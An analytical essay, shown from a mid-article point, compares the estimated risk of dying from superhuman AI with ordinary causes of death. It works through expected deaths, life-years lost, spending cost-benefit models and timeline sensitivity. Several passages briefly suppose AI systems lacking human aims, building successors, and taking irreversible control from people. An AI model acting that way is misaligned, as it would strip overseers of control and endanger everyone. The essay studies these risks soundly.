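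The 1 in 6 appears to come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, where it is his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Unlike Stern's 0.1%, Ord's figure is an estimate of the danger. But like Carlsmith's, it includes outcomes that people survive, and it covers more years than most people have left.

The comparison also sets several catastrophes combined against a single ordinary cause of death. Nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI are at least as different from each other as car crashes are from murder. A comparison that adds up all the catastrophes should also add up the ordinary causes, whose combined risk over a lifetime would be much higher.

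Correcting the comparison lowers the ratio, but perhaps not below one. If Ord's risk were spread evenly over the century, the chance of a catastrophe within a 79-year life would be about 13%, or 12 times the car-crash figure that Leigh's ratio implies. If such catastrophes killed half of living people on average, the ratio would fall to about six. Including disasters from which humanity recovers would raise it again, possibly by a lot. The factor of 15 has no sound basis, but a reader who trusts Ord's estimate could still conclude that catastrophes are more dangerous than cars.

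### Whether a forecast belongs beside a count

Even a comparison that follows all the rules is open to a more basic objection, because officials counted the deaths from heart disease, whereas the AI figure is a forecast. One reader of the 2022 post found it misleading to put such different numbers on one chart. Another calculated that if the AI estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, AI's share of early deaths could be anywhere from about 7% to 87%, and concluded that the post's title was too strong.

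The post's author replied that the ordinary figures are forecasts too, since they assume that death rates will stay the same. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives provisional rates for 2025 that are already lower than the 2024 rates in every age group, by about 4% for people aged 35–44.

New causes of death can also appear. COVID-19 was not on the official list of causes until 2020. Tejada-Vera and colleagues show that it was the fourth most common cause of death in 2022 and the tenth in 2023. By 2024 it had dropped to 15th. A ranking based on 2019 records would have omitted it, so the absence of past deaths is not evidence that a risk is zero.

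The reply is right in principle, but it understates how much less reliable the AI figures are. A 4% change in a death rate in one year rarely moves a major cause more than a place or two in the ranking. The child's ten-year risk from AI is 140 times higher with the high inputs than with the low ones, and even lower inputs are possible. Someone who accepts the low timeline but puts *d* at 0.1% would get a risk of 0.016% for the child, which is lower than the risk from accidents, cancer or road crashes.

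This uncertainty isn't a reason to move AI down the list, because a wide range that extends upward as well as downward can make a risk more serious. Suppose someone thinks the young man's risk from AI is equally likely to be 0.37%, 3.7% or 37%. His overall chance of being killed by AI is the average, 13.7%, well above the middle estimate.

A table can therefore list a forecast beside a death count if it labels each and gives a range for the forecast. AI's rank is worth reporting only where it stays about the same across that range. For the grandparent, AI could rank first, third or outside the top ten depending on the inputs, so it has no meaningful rank until someone chooses them. For the child, AI ranks first across a wide range of inputs, but not if one assumes the danger is very small.

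The table should also include other forecasts. The 2022 post left out nuclear war, so one reader added it, assuming a 0.39% yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia and a 50% chance that it would kill a person in Britain. Over 30 years, those figures give a risk of about 5.7%, higher than both the post's 3.7% for AI and its 5.3% for all ordinary causes. The author had not expected the risk from nuclear war to come close to that from ordinary causes, and added a note that ignoring other catastrophes had been a doubtful assumption. If the same estimate applied to Americans, the parent's risk from nuclear war would be about 1.9% over ten years, far above the risk from AI with the low inputs and a little below it with the middle ones.

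## Counting expected deaths and lost life-years worldwide

The timeline and *d* are the same for people everywhere, so scaling the calculation up to the whole world takes little more than a head count. There were about 8.3 billion people in July 2026, according to the United Nations projection in Statistics Times' *World population*. With the middle inputs, superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and a 5% chance of killing each person if it does:

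8.3 billion × 50% × 5% ≈ 208 million expected deaths

| Over the next ten years | Low inputs | Middle inputs | High inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected AI deaths | 13 million | 208 million | 1.9 billion |
| Compared with 650 million ordinary deaths | 2% | 32% | 290% |

The figures for AI include people who will die of something else before an AI catastrophe. Excluding them lowers the figures by only 2–3%, because fewer than 1% of people die in a typical year.

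About 63 million people died in 2025, according to Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023), and the number is rising as the world's population ages. The yearly UN projections in Statistics Times' *world death and birth rate* (2025) add up to 696 million ordinary deaths from 2027 through 2036. Some of these will be deaths of children born after 2026, who aren't among the people alive today. Five million children die every year, according to Our World in Data's *Child deaths, LGBT+ rights, electric vehicle sales, stopping aspiring autocrats, and more* (2026), and most of the young children who will die over the decade have not been born yet. Subtracting a little under 50 million for them leaves about 650 million. With the high inputs, AI would kill some of these people before they died of other causes, and expected ordinary deaths would fall to about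 540 million.

Even the low figure is large compared with the death tolls of recent disasters. According to UN data, about 17 million more people died in 2020 and 2021, the worst years of the Covid pandemic, than would have died if deaths had stayed at their 2019 level.

### Why 208 million deaths is not a forecast

Like the family's expected deaths, the 208 million is an average. If the middle value of *d*, 5%, means a 5% chance that everyone dies, then over ten years there is a 97.5% chance that AI kills nobody and a 2.5% chance that it kills everyone. If it instead means a 10% chance that half of humanity dies, the possible death tolls are zero and about 4 billion, but the average is the same.

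For ordinary deaths, the expected and actual numbers are usually close. The UN projects 64.6 million deaths for 2027, and the actual total will very probably be within a few million of that, because the deaths are mostly unrelated to one another. Even the COVID-19 pandemic raised the 2021 total only about 19% above the 2019 level.

Averaging treats very different dangers as equal. A pandemic that was certain to kill 208 million people would have the same expected deaths as a 2.5% chance of extinction. The pandemic would leave 8 billion people to look after the sick and carry on, while extinction would leave nobody, although by far the most likely result of running that risk is that no one dies. People can reasonably disagree about which danger is worse, and comparing expected deaths does not settle the question.

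The estimate is also hard to check. The low inputs imply a 99.8% chance that the next ten years pass without an AI catastrophe, and the high inputs imply a 77.5% chance. A decade without one would therefore be only weak evidence against the high inputs, even though they give 1.9 billion expected deaths.

Expected deaths are still useful for judging a change in the risk. A safety measure that lowered the ten-year chance under the middle inputs from 2.5% to 2.25% would prevent about 21 million expected deaths, regardless of how the remaining probability was divided between extinction and smaller disasters.

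### One person's lost years

A count of deaths gives a 5-year-old and a 95-year-old the same weight. A count of life-years lost gives more weight to the young, because it adds up the years each person would have lived had they not died.

Under the middle inputs, the 35-year-old parent has a 0.335% chance of being killed by AI in the first year and an average of 45.6 years left to live. The expected loss from that year is 0.335% × 45.6 = 0.153 years, or 56 days. The expected loss from the second year is 0.312% × 44.7, or 51 days. Adding up the losses for every year to the end of the life table gives a total of about 1.6 years.

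A quicker calculation gives the same answer. On average, the parent will live about 13.4 of those 45.6 years before superhuman AI arrives and 32.2 afterwards. The parent has a 5% chance of losing the later years to AI, so the expected loss is 5% of 32.2, or about 1.6 years. The same method gives an expected loss of about three years for the child and four months for the grandparent. The parent's expected loss is less than two months with the low inputs and about ten years with the high inputs.

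These are averages too, so nobody's life will be shortened by 1.6 years. The parent loses about 35 years if AI kills them and none otherwise.

### The world total

If everyone died at once, and each person would otherwise have lived another 40 years, the loss would be

8.3 billion × 40 ≈ 330 billion life-years

Forty years lost per death is a round number and probably a little low. The world's median age is close to 30, and GeoRank's *life expectancy* calculator, which uses the UN's 2026 life tables, gives a 30-year-old 48.0 more years. Shulman and Thornley calculate that Americans would lose about 14.6 billion life-years in a 2033 catastrophe, or about 44 each for a population of 330 million.

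The best-known earlier estimate is the one Lewis made in 2018. Its steps were:

1. There were 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5.
2. Each person would therefore lose 70.5 − 38 = 32.5 years, for a total of 247 billion.
3. Extinction has a 1% chance of happening this century, spread evenly, so the chance in any one year is 0.01%.
4. A project costing $1 billion a year would lower that chance by a hundredth, from 0.01% to 0.0099%.
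5. The yearly reduction is about 1.3 in a million, which saves about 330,000 years of life.
6. The cost per year of life is between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

The figures in the last three steps aren't exactly consistent. A hundredth of 0.01% is 1 in a million rather than 1.3 in a million, and $1 billion divided by 330,000 life-years is about $3,000 per year rather than $9,200. Both gaps presumably arise because Lewis used ranges for the inputs instead of single values. If a project might achieve almost nothing, the enormous cost per year saved in those cases raises the average. Lewis warned that the choice of ranges alone could change the answer by a factor of about two.

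The subtraction in the second step, which Lewis called very naive, gives too low a total because life expectancy at birth includes people who die young. The UN's current life expectancy at birth is 73.78 years, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026). Subtracting 30 from that leaves a 30-year-old 43.8 years, over four fewer than the life table gives. For people older than the life expectancy, the method gives negative numbers. With Lewis's figures, an 85-year-old has minus 14.5 years left, and the average of 32.5 includes these negative numbers. Repeating the subtraction with today's population and life expectancy, but Lewis's mean age, gives about 297 billion life-years instead of 330 billion.

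A commenter on Lewis's post reported another model's estimate of 245 billion quality-adjusted life-years. The agreement is a coincidence, because that model multiplied 25 years by the 9.8 billion people projected to be alive in 2050, many of whom had not been born when the commenter wrote.

Another commenter objected to the assumption that an extra year of life is good for the average person. Lewis replied that in the latest World Values Survey, Egypt was the only country where fewer than half of people called themselves happy, though many poorer countries had no data. The commenter then questioned whether people judge their own lives accurately. But most people try hard to avoid dying, and governments pay to protect people's lives without first checking whether they are happy, so a calculation about the risk of death can reasonably count the years.

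### Why the loss to people alive today shrinks

Each year without a catastrophe, people alive today live about 8 billion of the life-years that extinction could have taken from them, and some of them die. By the end of 2036, those still living would have about 250 billion life-years left, down from 330 billion.

A catastrophe ten years from now would kill about 9 billion people, including roughly 1.3 billion who have not been born yet. The total loss would be around 350 billion life-years, almost the same as if it happened today, but people alive today would lose a quarter fewer life-years.

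Whether to count the 1.3 billion depends on which person-affecting view one holds. Lewis distinguished a view on which only people who exist now matter from one that also includes people who will exist whatever we do. On the first view, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms no one, which most people find absurd. The second view avoids this by counting everyone alive when the bomb goes off, though it still gives no weight to people who would have been born afterwards. The calculations here count only people alive now, so they give lower totals for late arrival than the second view would.

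Allowing for the years people live before AI arrives, the expected loss over the next ten years is about 0.5 billion life-years with the low inputs, 7.5 billion with the middle ones and 70 billion with the high ones.

### Comparison with cancer and heart disease

People killed by AI would lose more years of life on average than people killed by most diseases, because extinction would kill people of every age and diseases mostly kill the old. If AI caused extinction today, the average person would lose about 40 years. Americans who die at 70, when the leading cause of death is cancer, lose 16 years, and those who die at 80, when it is heart disease, lose 9.4.

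Covid also killed mainly old people. Researchers who studied more than 1.2 million Covid deaths in 81 countries found that each person lost 16 years of life on average, according to Live Science's *At least 20 million years of life have been lost to COVID-19*. If each ordinary death over the next ten years also took 16 years of life, the total would be about 10 billion life-years. With the middle inputs, expected deaths from AI are about a third of ordinary deaths, but the expected life-years lost to AI are more than 70% of those lost to ordinary deaths.

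For the parent, cancer remains the bigger threat over a lifetime. Cancer causes about 20% of American deaths, while the parent has a 4.6% chance of being killed by AI under the middle inputs. *The fraction of life years lost after diagnosis (FLYLAD)*, a paper on the burden of cancer, includes a life table that gives 15.3 remaining years at age 75. The table assumes a high life expectancy at birth, 86.6 years, so it overstates the years lost to cancer in this comparison. If the typical cancer death comes at 75, cancer reduces the parent's life expectancy by about 3.1 years and AI reduces it by 1.6. Cancer is more than four times as likely to kill the parent, but the expected loss is only about twice as large.

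This difference will probably grow as people live longer. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to come at age 80 or later by the late 2050s, up from 17% in 1995. People who die of ordinary causes will then lose fewer years of life on average, while a catastrophe would still kill children.

### What safety policy pays to prevent a death

Governments already decide how much to spend on preventing deaths when they set rules for cars and pollution. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they will spend for each death prevented through small reductions in risk.

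As Shulman and Thornley explain, economists estimate the value of a statistical life from how much people will pay to lower their chance of dying this year by a small amount, often 1 in 10,000. They can ask people directly, or look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people will each pay $1,000 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

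In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this to AI. He had earlier modeled whether faster growth is worth the danger, but here he assumed that AI will be developed and examined how much to spend on making it safer. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). The $100,000 is a single payment for all the remaining years of a life, so if the danger is 10 to 20 years away, spreading the payment over that time comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year.

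Jones compares AI risk to Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to avoid it, mainly by limiting their economic activity. Jones argues that if this was reasonable, a similar sacrifice may be worthwhile to reduce an AI risk that many experts consider at least as large.

The comparison makes the sum less shocking, but as Jones admits, the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. People who stayed home were also protecting themselves, whereas someone who pays for AI safety research lowers their own risk only as much as everybody else's. The Covid response therefore doesn't show that people would pay as willingly for that research.

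### Jones's model

The model has one typical person, who cares only about their own life and divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. Everyone faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period, usually ten years, and more spending makes that risk smaller. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a life divided by a year's consumption. American consumption is about $56,000 a person, so *v* is about 180. With a risk of 1% and a cautious *η* of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which means spending about 1.8% of GDP.

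In the full model, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives a range from 5.9%, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 23.2%, if the risk is 2%. Also valuing one future generation would raise optimal spending to 29.5%.

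Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with the risk ranging from zero to 2% and wide ranges for most other inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and suggested at least 1% of GDP, over $310 billion a year.

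These results conflict with the model's value for a life, which is $10 million, or $100,000 per percentage point of risk. At that value, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 to each person, but spending 15.8% of a $56,000 income for ten years costs about $88,000.

The cause appears to be that the model counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. If it subtracted all ten years and kept Jones's other assumptions, the best amount to spend would be zero. Spending a full year's GDP would remove only a quarter of a percentage point of risk, worth about $25,000 a person. Spending would become worthwhile only if the ten-year risk were above about 2.4%, and the 2.5% in the middle inputs is barely higher. Most of the simulations would also give zero. The simpler formula has the same problem, and dividing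 its 1.8% by ten gives 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year.

The error does not affect the $100,000 figure, which requires no model. After the correction, the recommended spending is still $56 billion a year under the simple formula, but zero under the full model. The results differ because the simple formula treats the first few billion dollars as extremely effective, while the full model treats them as hardly more effective than the next trillion. Jones had no data on how effective the spending would be, and chose values that seemed plausible.

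### Shulman and Thornley's case for governments

Shulman and Thornley avoid this difficulty by estimating the cost of a particular set of measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 1.85% chance of such a catastrophe per decade. If the population is under 9 billion, each person's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or about 1%.

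Their measures include prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans is then:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.
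2. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade. Discounting it at 7% a year, the highest official rate, reduces it to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the cost.

Most of the assumptions are deliberately unfavorable. With a value of $11.8 million a life, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the United States. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for one country, on the unfavorable assumptions, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

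Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 points is a judgment, though. To defend it, they ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of them. This helps readers picture the claim but is not evidence for it. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by less than 0.005 points, so Shulman and Thornley assume that money is over 20 times as effective as it is in that baseline. Their higher figure seems easier to believe for a list of chosen measures, since a government can start with the cheapest and most promising.

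Their total also mostly supports spending on pandemic prevention. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, a small part of the cost, but their method can be applied to that part alone. Counting only Americans alive today, the $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. Someone who accepts the middle inputs would find that easy to believe, but someone who puts the whole ten-year risk from AI at 1 in 50,000 would have to think the spending could eliminate it.

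### Whether the same value applies to a shared risk

Economists derive the $10 million figure mostly from small dangers that kill people separately, such as falls from roofs. Applying it to the possible death of everyone means extrapolating far beyond the dangers they studied.

The figure of $10 million per life is a rate for small changes in risk. At that rate, avoiding a 25% risk would be worth $2.5 million, which most people could never pay. For 330 million Americans, $10 million each comes to $3.3 quadrillion, over a hundred times what the country produces in a year. As people spend more of their income on reducing risk, each further dollar is harder to give up, so the amount they will pay must rise more slowly than the risk. Jones's model allows for this. At a 1% risk it gave 15.8% of GDP, where simple multiplication would have given 40%. At a 0.5% risk, the model gave about 8.3% and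 multiplication about 10%.

But the relevant number for a particular safety measure is how much it changes the risk. Shulman and Thornley's measures would lower each American's risk by about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is close to the reductions economists ask people about, even though the catastrophe would be unlike any accident.

Someone who cares only about their own survival should pay as much to avoid a 1% chance of dying in a global disaster as to avoid a 1% chance of dying from an illness that threatens only them, because it makes no difference to them whether other people would die too.

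A government sees a larger difference. If it lowered 330 million separate risks by 0.055 percentage points each, it would almost certainly save about 181,500 lives. On Shulman and Thornley's minimum estimate, their measures would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe and saving more than 180 million Americans, and would otherwise make no difference to whether one happens. Cost-benefit analysis gives both programs the same value. A minister might prefer the first program to avoid having to explain spending $400 billion with no visible result, or the second if they thought the country's survival mattered in its own right.

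People also care about what they leave behind. Someone who buys a helmet is trying to avoid a death that their family and country would survive, so the amount people pay for helmets doesn't reflect the extra loss from extinction, which would leave no survivors. (The total already includes the deaths of a person's children, because each child's life is counted at $10 million.) Agencies have sometimes accepted that the way people die matters. The Environmental Protection Agency has recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths from accidents, and Shulman and Thornley suggest the same for nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. A parent who dreads outliving a child might find a shared death less terrible than a separate one, which would justify a lower value, but few people would be consoled that everyone else was dying too. So $10 million is probably too low for this kind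 of death.

The evidence on how much safety research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe is also weaker than the evidence on job risks. A roofer who wants extra pay for dangerous work can look up how many roofers died last year, but nobody has measured the effect of safety research. If a program's true effect were a tenth of the estimate, its benefit would be overstated tenfold, which is more than the ratio between the highest and lowest values in the official range for a life.

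## Testing how much the answer depends on dates and probabilities

The low, middle and high inputs change the arrival date and *d* together, so seeing which matters more requires changing one at a time. This also shows how dangerous AI would have to be to outrank any particular cause of death.

### Changing one input at a time

Doubling *d* doubles the risk from AI, for every person and every period.

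The date has a more complicated effect. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant and the median is *M* years away, the chance that superhuman AI arrives within *T* years is

1 − 2^(−*T*/*M*)

With a median of 10 years, this gives a 50% chance of arrival within ten years, and with a median of 5 years, it gives 75%. Because the chance can't exceed 100%, an earlier arrival could at most double the parent's ten-year risk under the middle inputs, whereas a higher *d* could multiply it by 20.

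The grid below gives the parent's chance of being killed by AI within 10 years and, after the slash, within 30 years. Both figures account for the chance that the parent dies of something else first.

| Median arrival | *d* = 0.1% | *d* = 1% | *d* = 5% | *d* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years away | 0.09% / 0.10% | 0.90% / 0.99% | 4.5% / 5.0% | 22% / 25% |
| 10 years away | 0.05% / 0.09% | 0.50% / 0.85% | 2.5% / 4.3% | 12% / 21% |
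| 25 years away | 0.02% / 0.05% | 0.24% / 0.54% | 1.2% / 2.7% | 6.0% / 14% |
| 50 years away | 0.01% / 0.03% | 0.13% / 0.33% | 0.64% / 1.6% | 3.2% / 8.2% |

The highest ten-year risk in the grid is about 1,700 times the lowest. The range of *d* accounts for a factor of 250 and the range of dates for a factor of 7. Over 30 years, the range of dates accounts for a factor of only 3.

That partly reflects which rows and columns the grid includes, but published estimates show the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives AGI roughly a 15% chance of arriving within ten years. With the same *d*, someone certain that it will arrive by then would get a ten-year risk less than seven times as high. Estimates of the danger run from well under 1% to over 99%. Two people who disagree about the parent's risk are therefore probably disagreeing mostly about *d* rather than about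 dates.

The date matters most for old people. Moving the median date from 10 to 40 years away lowers the child's lifetime risk by about a quarter and the grandparent's by more than 60%.

### How high *d* must be for AI to overtake other causes

Dividing the parent's chance of dying from an ordinary cause by the chance of living to see superhuman AI within the same period gives the *d* at which AI is equally likely to kill the parent. Over ten years, the values are:

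| Median arrival | Road crashes (0.14%) | Cancer (0.25%) | All ordinary causes (2.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years away | 0.16% | 0.28% | 2.4% |
| 10 years away | 0.28% | 0.50% | 4.3% |
| 25 years away | 0.58% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| 50 years away | 1.1% | 1.9% | 17% |

AI becomes a more likely cause of death than road crashes at a *d* that many skeptics would accept. For AI to exceed all other causes combined, *d* must be much higher. It must be higher still over 30 years, because the parent's ordinary risk of death rises to about 13%. Over that period, *d* would have to be about 16% with a ten-year median and about 40% with a 50-year median.

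These values depend heavily on age. With a ten-year median, AI is as likely as all ordinary causes together to kill the child within ten years if *d* is about 0.3%. For the grandparent, *d* would have to be over 50%.

The published estimates fall on different sides of these lines:

- The expert panel's answers suggest a *d* between 0.5% and 5%, and its dates are close to a 40-year median. With that median, AI overtakes road crashes at about 0.9%, cancer at 1.6% and everything combined at 13%. So the panel's estimates could put AI above or below road crashes and cancer, but well below all ordinary causes together.
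- The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. With a *d* of 0.38%, AI would overtake road crashes only if the median arrival were less than about 15 years away. Disasters with survivors would raise that *d*.
- The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to beat people at every task by 2047. With that median, AI overtakes all ordinary causes at a *d* between 7% and 8%. The researchers' median answer for extinction or disempowerment, 5%, is below this, and their mean, 16.2%, is well above it. If half of the mean represents deaths, it is still just above the line.
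- Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade is already a ten-year risk, so it needs no timeline. It is about five times the parent's risk from everything else.

AI systems give answers near the upper end of this list. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the question the researchers answered in 2023. Their median was 10%, and nine tenths of their estimates were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. If the 10% covered only deaths, it would put AI above all other causes combined for any median arrival up to about 25 years away. But the question also covers disempowerment, and the narrow range is weak evidence that 10% is right, because the models learned from much of the same text and their answers are far from independent.

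### Why the median date is not enough

The grid assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival. Two timelines with nearly the same median can give very different risks for a particular period.

Suppose someone can't decide between a 3-year median and a 50-year median and considers them equally plausible. Averaging the chances of arrival gives about 52% within ten years, almost the same as a ten-year median gives. But the chance of arrival within two years is 20% instead of 13%, and within 30 years it is 67% instead of 87.5%. (Averaging the two dates would be a mistake. A median of 26.5 years gives only a 23% chance within ten years.)

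Two people who both take the danger seriously can still differ widely, as a public exchange in 2026 shows. Jeff Kaufman, who is building an early warning system for engineered pandemics, published *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) on May 25. It explained why he and his wife had given away 81% of their income the year before and ended with predictions for 2028. He gave a 55% chance that the world would have changed substantially by then, mainly because of AI. This included about 10% for futures so bad that he would not be there to write a follow-up, nor his readers to read it. He added, "Don't put a lot of weight on these numbers!"

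A commenter thought 10% was far too high and put the chance at under 1% by mid-2028. The commenter also pointed out that about 99.3% of American men who reach 40 live to 42, so a 10% risk from AI would be about 95% of Kaufman's risk of dying in the next two years. (Those exact figures give 93%.) Kaufman agreed and thought AI's share of his own risk was probably a little higher, because he takes no drugs and doesn't drive much.

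The commenter then asked how Kaufman would spread the risk over time. Of the total risk by mid-2040, the commenter would put 1% before mid-2028, 5% before mid-2030, 20% before mid-2032 and 60% before mid-2035, but was unsure whether the total should be 10% or 70%. Kaufman put 40%, 80%, 90% and 95% before the same dates, with a total of 25%, and called his answer very off the cuff. Using the same total for both patterns separates the disagreement about timing from any disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

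| Chance of dying in a global catastrophe | By mid-2028 | By mid-2030 | By mid-2032 | By mid-2035 | By mid-2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 10% | 20% | 22% | 24% | 25% |
| The commenter's pattern, same total | 0.25% | 1.25% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| High inputs, starting in mid-2026 | 9% | 15% | 19% | 22% | 24% |

Kaufman's numbers are close to the high inputs. The commenter's numbers don't fit a constant yearly chance. The commenter puts half of the risk before late 2034, about eight years after the exchange. A constant yearly chance with the same halfway point would put about 15% of the risk in the first two years, 15 times the commenter's share.

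If the 35-year-old parent faced these risks instead, AI would account for 97% of their risk of dying in the first two years under Kaufman's pattern and 42% under the commenter's. Over the whole 14 years, it would account for about 88% under either pattern. The argument about the 95% was therefore almost entirely about timing, and Kaufman said that timelines explained most of the difference between him and the commenter.

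If Kaufman is alive in mid-2030, his own pattern puts his remaining risk over the next decade at about 6%, so he should feel much safer. Under the commenter's pattern, the remaining risk would be 24%. Surviving until then would do little to show who was right, though, because the chance of it is 80% under Kaufman's numbers and nearly 99% under the commenter's.

Kaufman expected the danger so soon because he thought much of it lay in futures where AI advances too fast for society to build defenses. He thought engineered pandemics were a large part of the early risk, along with drones, toxins and a collapse of the food supply. Some of these could happen before superhuman AI exists, and so fall outside *d*.

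Some recent forecasts also place a lot of risk in the early years. Paul Christiano's September estimates imply that the yearly chance of losing control of AI rises from 4% in the first year to nearly 6% in each of the next two. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months and called for a pause. The formula can't include this later view because it doesn't come with a probability.

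The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of superhuman AI before 2028. The parent has about a 0.18% chance of dying of ordinary causes by then, so a *d* of between 0.3% and 0.5% would make AI as dangerous as all ordinary causes combined. Under the commenter's pattern, the same period would be among the safest of the next 14 years.

### When early arrival is also more dangerous

Both formulas assume that *d* doesn't depend on when superhuman AI arrives. Many people who worry about AI think an early arrival would be worse, because researchers would have had less time to learn how to control it. The 2022 post gives this reason for expecting the 7.9% to be substantially higher if AGI came soon. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027, and write that companies are not on track to make such a system share human aims. They think people would be in an extremely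 bad position if a company used a system without those aims to build more capable successors.

One can include this by letting *d* fall over time. Suppose *d* is 10% for an immediate arrival of superhuman AI and halves with every ten years of delay. With a ten-year median arrival, the average *d* across arrival dates is still 5%, as in the middle inputs. But the parent's ten-year risk rises from 2.5% to about 3.7%, because earlier arrivals are now more dangerous.

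Delay is also more valuable if *d* falls over time. With a constant *d* of 5%, moving the median from 10 years away to 40 lowers the parent's lifetime risk from 4.6% to 2.7%, but only because the parent is more likely to die of something else first, which is little benefit. If *d* halves every ten years, the same delay lowers the risk from about 4.9% to 1.9%, and most of the reduction comes from AI being safer when it arrives.

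How quickly *d* really falls is unknown. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and it has a certain chance of happening each month if it has not happened already. These monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a probability of

1 − e^(−*H*)

A month of safety research lowers the hazard in every following month, because what people learn also protects them from later, stronger AI. For a very dangerous case, the paper cites an AI Futures Project illustration in which the chance of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff is 75%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. If extra research halved the hazard, the probability would fall only to 50%. Research would have to make the hazard 27 times smaller to bring the probability down to 5%.

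A few years of delay could therefore achieve a great deal or very little, depending on how much each month of research helps. The paper calls this its central unknown and says nobody has measured it. Calendar time may also be a poor measure of safety progress. The paper cites Dario Amodei's argument that current AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, a year of delay just before superhuman AI arrives could help more than several years of delay much earlier, and superhuman AI that arrives after decades of little progress might be no safer than if it arrived in the 2030s.

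Forecasters' opinions are also a weak guide. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and researchers in existential risk, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Even a strong correlation would not have shown that early arrival causes danger, because people who think AI is advancing fast may just be more inclined to worry about AI in general.

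The dependence between dates and danger matters even to someone who believes that delay makes AI no safer, if they are unsure which of two camps is right and the camps disagree about both. Suppose they think it equally likely that the worried are right, with a 3-year median and a *d* of 25%, and that the unworried are right, with a 50-year median and a *d* of 1%. The parent's ten-year risk is 22.4% in the first case and 0.13% in the second, so the average is about 11%. Averaging the chances of arrival within ten years (52%) and the values of *d* (13%) separately, then multiplying them, would give under 7%, because this ignores that the early dates go with the high danger.

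### Whether a ranking means anything when *d* is so uncertain

Readers of the 2022 post argued at length about how to treat uncertainty about the danger. The critic who had put AI's share of early deaths anywhere from 7% to 87% thought it strange to call a wildly speculative event more likely than a well-studied one, because this suggests far more certainty than anyone has. The critic thought a range of 0.5% to 50% would be more accurate than 5%, because it would show how little anyone knows.

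The post's author asked what such a range would mean. A range for a mountain's height contains a true height, but a probability already expresses uncertainty, and the author could not see what a range around it would be uncertain about. The best interpretation the author found was that the range describes what they might believe after thinking about the question for much longer. The author also argued that governments have to compare the risk of nuclear war with ordinary dangers, however speculative the estimate of that risk is, and that an unreliable estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

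Other readers disagreed about how error ranges around guessed probabilities affect an audience. One thought the ranges make the guesses look more rigorous than they are. Another answered that leaving them out creates even more false confidence.

A range for *d* makes sense if it stands for facts that somebody could in principle discover. For example, *d* might be 0.2% if the methods that keep today's AI under control still work on superhuman AI, and 20% if they fail. The range then describes how far the estimate would move if people found out. The critic was right that this is useful information, but people can still rank the risks now, and they need the average to do it.

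### Why the average matters, and not the midpoint

When estimates differ by factors of ten, their average is well above their midpoint on a log scale, as it was for the young man's risk in the 2022 post. People naturally look for that midpoint, which is 2% for estimates of 0.2% and 20%.

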